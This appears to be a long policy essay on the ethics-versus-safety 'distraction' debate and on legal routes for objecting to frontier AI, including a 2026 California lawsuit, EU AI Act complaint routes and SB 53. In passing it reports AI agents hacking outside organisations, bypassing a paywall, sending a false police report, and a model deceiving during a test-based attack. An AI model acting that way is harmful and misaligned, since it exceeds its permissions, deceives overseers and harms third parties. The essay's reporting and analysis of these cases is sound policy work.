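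*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports critics' complaints that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential posts, while researchers who spent careers on algorithmic harm struggled for funding. People on the other side dispute this imbalance and deny that money for one cause must come out of the other's budget.

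People who fear catastrophe also argue from urgency. They say that nobody has a reliable way to make a highly capable system's goals compatible with human ones, and that nobody could repair the damage after an extinction. On this view, working only on biased algorithms is futile because it does nothing to prevent the larger disaster. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* wrote, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, describes such critics as wanting to push the issue aside or into the distant future. The word "tomorrow's" does assume that the danger is a later one, while experts disagree about when a catastrophe could happen. Jacob Coxon's warning, for example, concerned the end of this decade.

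A third group thinks the two sides disagree less than they suppose. Bristow and colleagues point out that both blame competition between companies and weak accountability, and that both support many of the same regulations. It is also misleading to call bias a "short-term" problem and uncontrollable systems a "long-term" one, since bias will not disappear soon and an uncontrollable system could do damage within a decade. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, as saying that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention.

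Present harms may make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity. Disinformation, for instance, could make it harder for governments to cooperate during a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate the size of the effect. The pause letter cites it in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots". The signatories of the Bletchley letter similarly said that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

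These connections weaken the idea that anyone must choose a side, but a regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide what to inspect. Bristow and colleagues also think one disagreement is real. People who expect AI to escape human control will divide the same budget differently from people who consider this nearly impossible, however much they agree about corporate accountability.

### Breaking the claim into parts

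*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. One version of the argument holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention from present harms. For this to be true, hype must have increased, the talk must have caused the increase, and the hype must distract people from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first two steps, that ChatGPT's release in 2022 caused both the investment and the fear.

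They took another version of the argument more seriously. Technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. But they observed that companies had recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms to their brands, which a company using warnings of extinction to hide those harms would probably avoid doing.

This analysis identifies what critics would need to show, but it can't establish whether warnings of catastrophe have crowded out reports of present harm. The warnings might affect public concern, research, funding and policy differently, and researchers have most directly studied the effects on public concern and research.

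### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment 4,800 Americans.

In one experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

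As intended, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms, which would be negative if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

| Experiment | Capability (5-point scale) | Likelihood (10-point scale) | Impact (10-point scale) |
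|---|---|---|---|
| February | +0.18 | not measured | not measured |
| May | not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for making many comparisons, only the February increase was clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction argument. The 0.42-point fall in May just missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051). They repeated the measure in June with more people and found no fall. The June results are consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as May's looks unlikely.

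Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them. At least in early 2024, fear of extinction did not dominate the public's view of AI.

The experiments measured reactions to a few minutes of reading, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate themselves as more worried about everything at once, but a parliamentary committee cannot spend the same afternoon on both runaway AI and tenant screening. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as humanlike, similarly takes the result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

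### Two research literatures

Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers with whom and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart. They say in their abstract that a few papers account for most of the links between the two fields, but they measured authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators between the fields.

This makes cooperation seem to depend on very few people. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels on the same network, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific people connect almost everyone, whatever the subject. Their better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

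They suggest that this separation stems from the distraction argument and from engineers' complaint that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to implement, but they tested neither explanation. Separation also differs from crowding out, since two fields can ignore each other while both grow.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the problems that researchers study. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, and found several shared concerns:

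- **Explaining AI decisions.** Ethics researchers ask whether a person affected by an automated decision gets an explanation they can use. Safety researchers more often examine a model's internal workings so that they can monitor or control it.
- **Testing.** Both fields question whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure.
- **Human values.** Both study how to find out what people want and make systems act accordingly.

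Racial disparity and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision appeared almost only in ethics papers, while catastrophic risk appeared almost only in safety papers. One of the researchers sorted the papers into these categories without an independent check, so the boundaries are approximate.

Few papers were openly hostile to the other field. About 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, compared with 0.3% of safety papers. Safety researchers may be more generous, or they may have less reason to object if their own priorities are prevailing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also noticed that papers which engaged with the other field named discrimination as a risk more often than other papers did, but offered methods to reduce it less often. The differences were not statistically significant after correction.

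### Whose harms count as safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined a larger set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and classified the paper's main focus. The table shows how the share of papers with each focus changed. The last row includes general machine learning and work on reliability.

| Main focus | 2020 | 2025 |
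|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 papers (0.5%) | 1,282 papers (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 papers (4.6%) | 1,213 papers (6.0%) |
| Everything else | 6,594 papers (94.9%) | 17,665 papers (87.6%) |

Safety research grew much faster than ethics research and overtook it in 2025, but both gained share from the rest of the field. The pattern closest to crowding out appears at the seven mainstream conferences, where the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025 while safety had reached 6.4%. Safety could have displaced ethics there, but interest in fairness may instead have declined for unrelated reasons. Paper counts can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many people.

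Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether self-described safety research addresses harm to Black people, and they had to avoid building the answer into their definitions. They defined safety narrowly, as work on problems such as loss of control, misuse and catastrophic risk, because developers' safety frameworks use a similar definition. They usually classified work on social bias in language models as ethics. A finding that research on race belongs to ethics would therefore follow partly from these definitions.

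They therefore relied on three measures that they describe as independent of the category labels:

- **Mentions of race in safety papers.** Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.
- **Vocabulary.** Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety.
- **Place of publication.** Three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers on race, although they accounted for only 2.5% of all the papers.

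The count of mentions is less independent than Silva and Oduro suggest, because it depends on which papers were defined as safety papers. If a study of racial bias is classed as ethics, it cannot raise the number of safety papers that mention race. Vocabulary and place of publication are better evidence because researchers chose both, but they show how researchers present their work, not whether a safety conference would have rejected it.

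Some of the papers on race studied safety measures. Toxic language filters, hate speech detectors and alignment training can harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The papers that reported this harm presented it as an ethical problem, even though a safety measure had caused it.

The study also complicates the claim that catastrophic risk dominates safety research. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, concerned AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or alignment training. Researchers may do that work because they fear a catastrophe, and many studies of catastrophic risk appear in preprints and company reports, which Silva and Oduro left out. But the safety papers that outnumbered ethics papers in 2025 were mostly about how models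 behave.

Few safety papers discussed people, whatever their subject. About 11% mentioned harm to individuals or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and about 1% used studies of human participants. This is consistent with Bo and colleagues' finding that technical researchers value such studies less. The choice of method also affects who can contribute, because a family's account of a wrong decision can be evidence in an interview study but not in an automated benchmark.

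Silva and Oduro explain the pattern with the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. They also repeat a claim that the safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics. Their counts are consistent with Wynter's argument, but also with more ordinary explanations, such as researchers' training or the history of the conferences.

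### Funding and policy

None of these studies measured funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left it for later research. Silva and Oduro say that political and monetary influence helped safety dominate, but they counted papers rather than grants.

A proper test would compare grants for research on catastrophic risk and on present harms before and after 2023, and trace the source of the new safety money. Fairness research lost out if a university moved one of its posts to catastrophic risk, but ethics researchers may have lost nothing if the money came from a new donor who cares only about extinction. Bo and colleagues found that a lack of time, funding and access to participants was the main obstacle to research with people, but they did not ask in their survey whether safety projects had taken the money.

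The limited evidence from policy is mixed. People who care about bias and privacy may have lost attention when the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped those subjects, but that depends on what governments do with the work of the broader United Nations panel. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee adopted a version of the distraction argument, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

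The near-term security risks the committee had in mind were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. They did not include biased loan decisions or unfair dismissals. Officials who stop worrying about extinction may therefore turn to other security problems and leave the signatories of the Bletchley letter no better off. The same article adds that a focus on immediate harms can also miss harm in poorer countries, where disinformation had already done damage before chatbots arrived.

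### One term for different dangers

The two sides can sit on the same committee partly because "AI safety" is vague. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it is. This is almost the opposite of boundary-work, which draws a line between groups that a boundary object brings together.

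Wang compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The *Blueprint* treats discrimination as a safety problem and calls for independent audits of systems in ordinary use. SB 1047 was mainly about preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. President Biden's executive order on AI used "safety" broadly enough to cover civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons, so groups with little else in common could all support it.

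Anyone who writes a test or a rule has to specify which harms it covers. Silva and Oduro report that developers' frameworks mostly concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of releasing a model without promised safeguards because OpenAI's framework had a category for cybersecurity. A tenants' group with equally good evidence of racial bias would find no relevant promise to cite in most of these frameworks.

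Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, objected to the narrow meaning of "existential" during the Bletchley summit. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had taken the opposite view a few months earlier, in an interview that Silva and Oduro quote. "Once we're all extinct," he said, other issues "cease to even matter". Harris judged a disaster by what it does to the person harmed and Tegmark by how many people it would kill, so more data on deepfakes or extinction would not prove either of them wrong.

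A definition of safety can therefore deny people standing even when everyone believes them, unlike testimonial injustice. Suppose a toxicity filter keeps deleting the posts of a man who writes in African American English. Under the *Blueprint*, this is a safety failure, and the people responsible for safety should answer him. If the definition covered only mass casualties, they could accept everything he says and still tell him that it is someone else's responsibility.

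## Who may object under present law, and what would make the procedure legitimate?

People whose objections a company ignores can sometimes get an answer through a court or a regulator. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits asked a California judge to stop five developers from building more capable AI. Before the judge considers whether AI is dangerous, the non-profits must show that they are entitled to sue. Under the law they chose, that depends on whether they have lost money or property.

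### The suit against five developers

The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head, Brendan Steinhauser, had accused OpenAI of using subpoenas to silence its critics. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful:

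- recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI;
- trying to create superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence that matches people at most mental tasks;
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, reports that the nonprofits want a court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the filing, and from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research towards more capable AI. To grant this, a judge would need a way to measure capability, since a new model may be better than the old one at programming but worse at something else.

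Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs argue the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they begin with the July attack on Hugging Face, then allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. These incidents, which the plaintiffs take from press reports, vary greatly in seriousness.

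The plaintiffs rely mostly on the defendants' own words to support their claims about the larger dangers. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the plaintiffs write. This is a clever way to avoid the question of credentials, because the companies can hardly argue that their own executives don't understand AI.

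But the quotations are weaker evidence than they look. Companies list severe risks in filings partly so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned. The plaintiffs also say that Sam Altman "announced" in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, gives a fuller quotation that includes the words "sort of", and says Altman was probably joking. Its author had little reason to be kind to OpenAI, having asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate its safety measures.

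Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of present control problems substantial but the case for this particular order much harder to make. He objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict aircraft or medicines with complete certainty either, but people use them because others have assessed and limited the risks. The plaintiffs could answer that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's evidence, attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's controls.

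### Lost money or property

Before 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, even without being harmed. Some lawyers and business people complained that attorneys with no client and no evidence that anyone had been misled were using it to file frivolous suits against small firms. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64. *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, as reproduced by Public.Law, now requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice in question.

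This is difficult for a campaign group, which usually objects to something that happens to other people. Since 2004 it has not been able to rely on injuries to its members. The most useful precedent for the non-profits is a case that the California Medical Association brought against Aetna, a health insurer that discouraged doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents more than 37,000 doctors, thought this interfered with medical judgement. Before it sued, its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide, helping affected doctors and asking two state agencies to intervene.

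Two lower courts held that the association had lost nothing. The appeal court reasoned that helping doctors was its normal work, and that if such work counted as a loss, any advocacy group could once again sue over its members' injuries. The state's Supreme Court disagreed. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), Justice Evans wrote that staff time has economic value even when staff are salaried, because an organisation that spends it on one problem cannot spend it on another. The time counts if the organisation spent it responding to a practice that threatened a genuine mission it already had, and if the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit. Even a tiny loss is enough. The court held only that the association had enough evidence of a loss for a trial on that question. It did not decide whether the association had proved the loss or whether Aetna's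 policy was lawful.

The four non-profits seem to have had this ruling in mind. Swenson reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with acute harms threatened by each company's models. If Heat Initiative's staff spent a week writing a guide to chatbots for parents, for instance, that week could count toward standing, unlike time spent deciding which companies to sue.

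The companies could reply that a guide to chatbots in general may be hard to connect with an unlawful practice at Meta in particular. They could add that the work responded to existing systems, whereas the order would mainly stop future ones. They could also cite *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose something. Federal rules about who may sue do not bind a state court applying state law, but Proposition 64 expressly borrowed the federal idea of injury, so the companies may ask California's judges to reconsider.

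A Californian who fears dying in an AI catastrophe has no case under this law, because fear is not a financial loss, but an organisation that paid someone to write a leaflet about the danger may have one. The test keeps out lawyers without clients, as the voters wanted, but it has almost nothing to do with who is most at risk or who understands the technology. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that attorneys doubted anyone could sue to prevent such a disaster.

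California's attorney general, district attorneys, and some city and county lawyers can skip this test because they sue in the name of the people of California. *Ca. Bus. and Prof. Code § 17203* (Casemine) exempts them from the limits on suing for others. They can also seek civil penalties, which private plaintiffs under this law cannot. Voters can remove an attorney general who brings foolish cases, so there is less need for a financial test. Anyone may ask these officials to act, but they may decline.

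Attorneys general elsewhere have used their own states' laws. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in November, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to pause, but a state's objection clearly gets attention. Eight more states sued in October and want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

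Other people have sued because developers might go too slowly. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. The two suits don't strictly contradict each other, since a court order is not an agreement between competitors. But each judge will hear from only one part of the public, and neither has the job of hearing both and deciding how fast AI should develop.

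### Complaints, data and reports

Regulators offer ways to object that don't require a financial loss. The European Union's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, contain several, and California's SB 53 contains two more.

| Route | Who may use it | For what | What they must supply | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Any suspected breach of the Act | Grounds for the suspicion | A national authority must take the complaint into account |
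| AI Act, Article 89 | Businesses that build someone else's general-purpose model into their own systems | A breach by the model's provider | The facts, the rule concerned and the reasons | Nobody has an explicit duty to reply |
| AI Act, Article 90 | A scientific panel of independent experts | A model that poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the test for "systemic risk" | A reasoned alert | The European Commission may investigate |
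| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Data about the risks of very large platforms and search engines | A research plan, proof of independence, details of funding and data security | The company must provide the data once the regulator asks |
| SB 53, public reports | Anyone | A "critical safety incident" | The date, a short description and why it qualifies | Nobody has an explicit duty to reply |
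| SB 53, whistleblowers | Employees whose job involves the risk of such incidents | A serious danger or a breach of the law | Reasonable cause to believe it | Large developers must send monthly updates on anonymous internal reports |

The European routes roughly follow the three views of who deserves a hearing. Article 90 gives a special role to people with technical competence, Article 40 depends on independence and access, and Article 85 is open to affected people and everyone else.

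Article 85 of the AI Act allows the widest range of people to complain. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software can use it, and so can a neighbour who merely disapproves. But complainants have no explicit right to a decision. European data-protection law gives them stronger rights, because they can go to court if the authority does not tell them the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months. The AI Act has no similar deadline.

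Anyone worried about frontier models faces another difficulty, because complaints under Article 85 go to national authorities, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. An ordinary person's objection can still reach the Commission, but only if a national authority passes it on by asking the Commission to use its powers.

A complaint must also concern a duty that already applies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, to as late as December 2027. Until a rule applies, a rejected job applicant has no breach of it to report, even if they can show that the hiring software is biased.

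Article 89 favours businesses that may see a model's faults early because they test it in their own products. But these businesses depend on the provider, which could charge them more or cut them off, so they have a reason to keep quiet similar to the evaluator's. The scientific panel is better protected because its members must be independent of AI providers, though its alerts do not oblige the Commission to act.

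The AI Office can act without a complaint. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to those incidents. An outsider who alleged similar hacking would face the same legal uncertainty with much less information than the Office.

Only Article 40 of the Digital Services Act regularly gives outsiders the evidence they need to object. A platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request for data, and may do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself which trade secrets to remove from METR's reviews.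 The Commission has also enforced the duty to provide access, fining the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 covers only services that the Commission has designated, which generally have at least 45 million users a month in the EU. A model is not such a service on its own, although a chatbot might be covered as part of a platform or search engine. Researchers must also be vetted to get private data, which requires a connection to a research organisation, so ProPublica's journalists and the artist Reid Southen would probably not have qualified. Some public data is available under looser rules.

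SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but it defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to produce it is excluded. The false report to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify. The deception in the July attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because it happened in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking rather than to produce deception. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office won't begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries until 2027.

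SB 53 also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. This protection covers people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees still get more than any outsider, because a large developer has to tell them every month what it has done about an anonymous report.

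Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of violating it but could not sue. A group might try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which Justice Evans explains "borrows" rules from other statutes and lets plaintiffs sue over violations of them. But the group would have to show that it lost money, and the developer would argue that legislators deliberately left enforcement to the state.

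The same question arises for AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law has no enforcement clause of its own. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, expects that if anyone enforces it, the attorney general will, through the Unfair Competition Law. SpaceX's AI division is challenging AB 2013 as a violation of free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undo other transparency laws too. That would hurt watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which rely on what developers have to publish.

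None of these laws expressly protects an outsider who tests a commercial model in breach of its terms of service. Researchers who do this still depend on companies' voluntary safe harbours.

### Relevance, credibility and fair process

An outsider may have a right to complain and still think the process is a sham. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) studied when scientific advice on the environment and development leads people to act. They concluded that the people involved must see the advice as relevant to their decision, credible (technically sound) and legitimate. By legitimate they meant that its producers were unbiased, respected people's differing values and treated opposing interests fairly. This is narrower than the everyday sense, so "fair process" is a clearer name.

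The three qualities can conflict. A small committee of specialists may write a sounder document than a large assembly, but those left out may not accept it. Including every interested group may make the process fairer but the result too late or too vague to use. Cash and colleagues found that effective systems invest in communication between experts and decision-makers, translating each side's language, and mediating between interests. But they studied people's perceptions, and a process that everyone considers fair can still reach the wrong answer.

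The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a useful test because so many people took part. The AI Act sets obligations for providers of these models, and the voluntary code gives them a way to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 people joined the drafting in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, produced three drafts, and the Commission published the final code in July 2025.

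The code was relevant because the duties it explains took effect only a few weeks after it was published. The chairs' expertise and independence made it more credible than a code written by the companies would have been. But they had to write rules for a science without settled methods, so the code asks developers of the most capable models to use state-of-the-art evaluations and leaves much of the argument about which evaluations qualify for later. It also requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, which should help if developers don't choose only friendly ones.

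Fair process was the weak point. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office may invite model providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil-society groups, academics and others "may support the process". In practice, providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave companies privileged access. The workshops made practical sense because only the providers knew whether some proposals would work. The same reason would justify separate workshops for people who know how AI systems have harmed them.

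Rights groups were also unhappy with the list of dangers. The final code names four risks that developers of highly capable models must assess if they sign the safety chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they decide for themselves whether to include discrimination.

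Some companies objected that the code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went far beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta could refuse to sign and try to prove its compliance another way, while the rights groups had nothing to withhold, so complaints from both sides do not show that the code struck a fair balance.

The US Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and would leave stricter state laws in force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval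 before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Evaluators with offices inside a company could see what the Midas Project could not, and unlike that of METR's staff, their access would not depend on the company's goodwill. That should make their findings more credible. But an evaluator who works beside a company's engineers for years may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. Rotating the evaluators and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards would reduce these risks, though the restrictions might put off skilled people whom the companies can pay much more.

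The proposal is weaker on relevance, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its fairness would depend as much on whom the evaluators answer to and who can propose questions as on access. If the evaluators answer only to the government, a tenants' group or an outside virologist will have to trust them, just as readers now have to trust METR. The tenants' group could take part if it could propose a question, such as whether a model treats speakers of African American English differently, and receive a reasoned answer.

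Secrecy would undermine all of this, because outsiders cannot object to the decisions in a government review they cannot read, even though the review may make a model safer. According to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, an ethics watchdog sued the Trump administration in September for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. As with biosecurity tests, the government could publish its evaluators' methods and disagreements without the hazardous details.

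### How much an objector should have to prove

The three bills also differ over who has the burden of proof. In the November lawsuit, the non-profits have to prove their case, and the companies can continue until they do. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval first, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. When the evidence is poor, as it often is for frontier models, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

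Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments will neglect dangers that are hard to study if they set a very high standard of evidence for regulation. People who ask for "evidence-based" AI policy often want such a standard, under which governments would act only on well-established risks. The paper points out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used similar language to delay regulation for years. AI developers also hold much of the evidence, so a company that had to act only once a risk was proven would have a reason not to look for proof. The paper proposes 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study the risks.

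The history supports caution about industry demands for proof, but the alarms about tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be justified. False alarms, such as the fear of recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, would support the opposite conclusion. If opponents of the research at Harvard had won a permanent ban, medicine might have lost a great deal.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) defend the other side's slogan in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, but they too want governments to help produce evidence. Their proposals include having companies disclose more about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers. So the two camps largely agree about disclosure and testing, but they disagree more about what a developer should have to do while evidence is still being gathered.

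A simple calculation explains why no single standard of proof will do. Suppose an objector wants a precaution that costs *c*. The feared harm would cost *L* and has a probability *p* without the precaution, which would remove a share *r* of that risk. On average the precaution is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, which means that

*p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

An extra round of tests that costs $2 million and would halve the chance of a $1 billion loss is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.4%. A pause in development that costs $20 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. An objector should therefore need much less evidence to get a test than to get a pause.

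The plaintiffs in the November suit would reply that a catastrophe could cost far more than $100 billion. If the loss were $10 trillion, the same pause would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.4%. If the loss were human extinction, which many people would consider worse than any financial loss, almost any probability would be enough. The calculation then stops being a useful guide, because the companies can answer with an equally speculative benefit, such as the lives that a delayed cure would have saved. Somebody has to judge whether the probability is well supported, for example by an experiment, an incident or a described mechanism that critics have failed to refute.

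The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early may turn out to be useless, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A sensible system would make the first steps easy. Anyone who gives a specific reason for concern should get a reasoned reply. An objector who shows how the harm could plausibly happen should be able to get the relevant evidence released, at least to an independent reviewer. A demonstrated failure should lead to further tests or restrictions. A general halt should require strong evidence that the danger is large and that lesser measures would not work.

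By this standard, the November plaintiffs have more than enough evidence to deserve an answer. The July attack was real, and METR's investigation confirmed much of what was alarming about it. Their evidence would also support an order to let independent investigators look further. It is much less clear that the evidence supports a freeze on all more capable models at five companies, including those that played no part in the attack. The Unfair Competition Law may make this harder to resolve, since the court will first spend time on the non-profits' staff hours.

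### The costs of hearing more people

Wider access would bring in bad complaints along with good ones. Some would be mistaken, some would come from competitors, and AI can now write thousands of plausible complaints in an afternoon. Proposition 64 dealt with bad complaints by restricting who may complain. A short first review of each complaint would do less damage than such a restriction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority receives 10,000 complaints a year and that 100 of them are well founded. A quick review passes 90 of the well-founded complaints and 5% of the rest, or 495. The authority then has 585 cases to investigate, 94% fewer than it received, and has wrongly rejected ten complaints. If it tells those ten people why, they can correct their complaints and try again. A rule that only those who have lost money may complain could easily exclude more than ten of the 100,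 because losing money has no connection with whether a complaint is true.

Delay is a more serious problem. The California Medical Association sued Aetna in July 2012, and in July 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled only that the question of whether the association could sue should go to trial. Developers replace their models within months. If every objection automatically stopped a release until someone resolved it, anyone could hold up a product for years, even one that fixes a dangerous fault in its predecessor. But if objections never stop a release, the answer may come after the model has gone out of use. Short deadlines for replies would help, as would a power to suspend a release in the rare cases where the possible harm is severe and irreversible. Cambridge's 1976 moratorium was a suspension of this kind.

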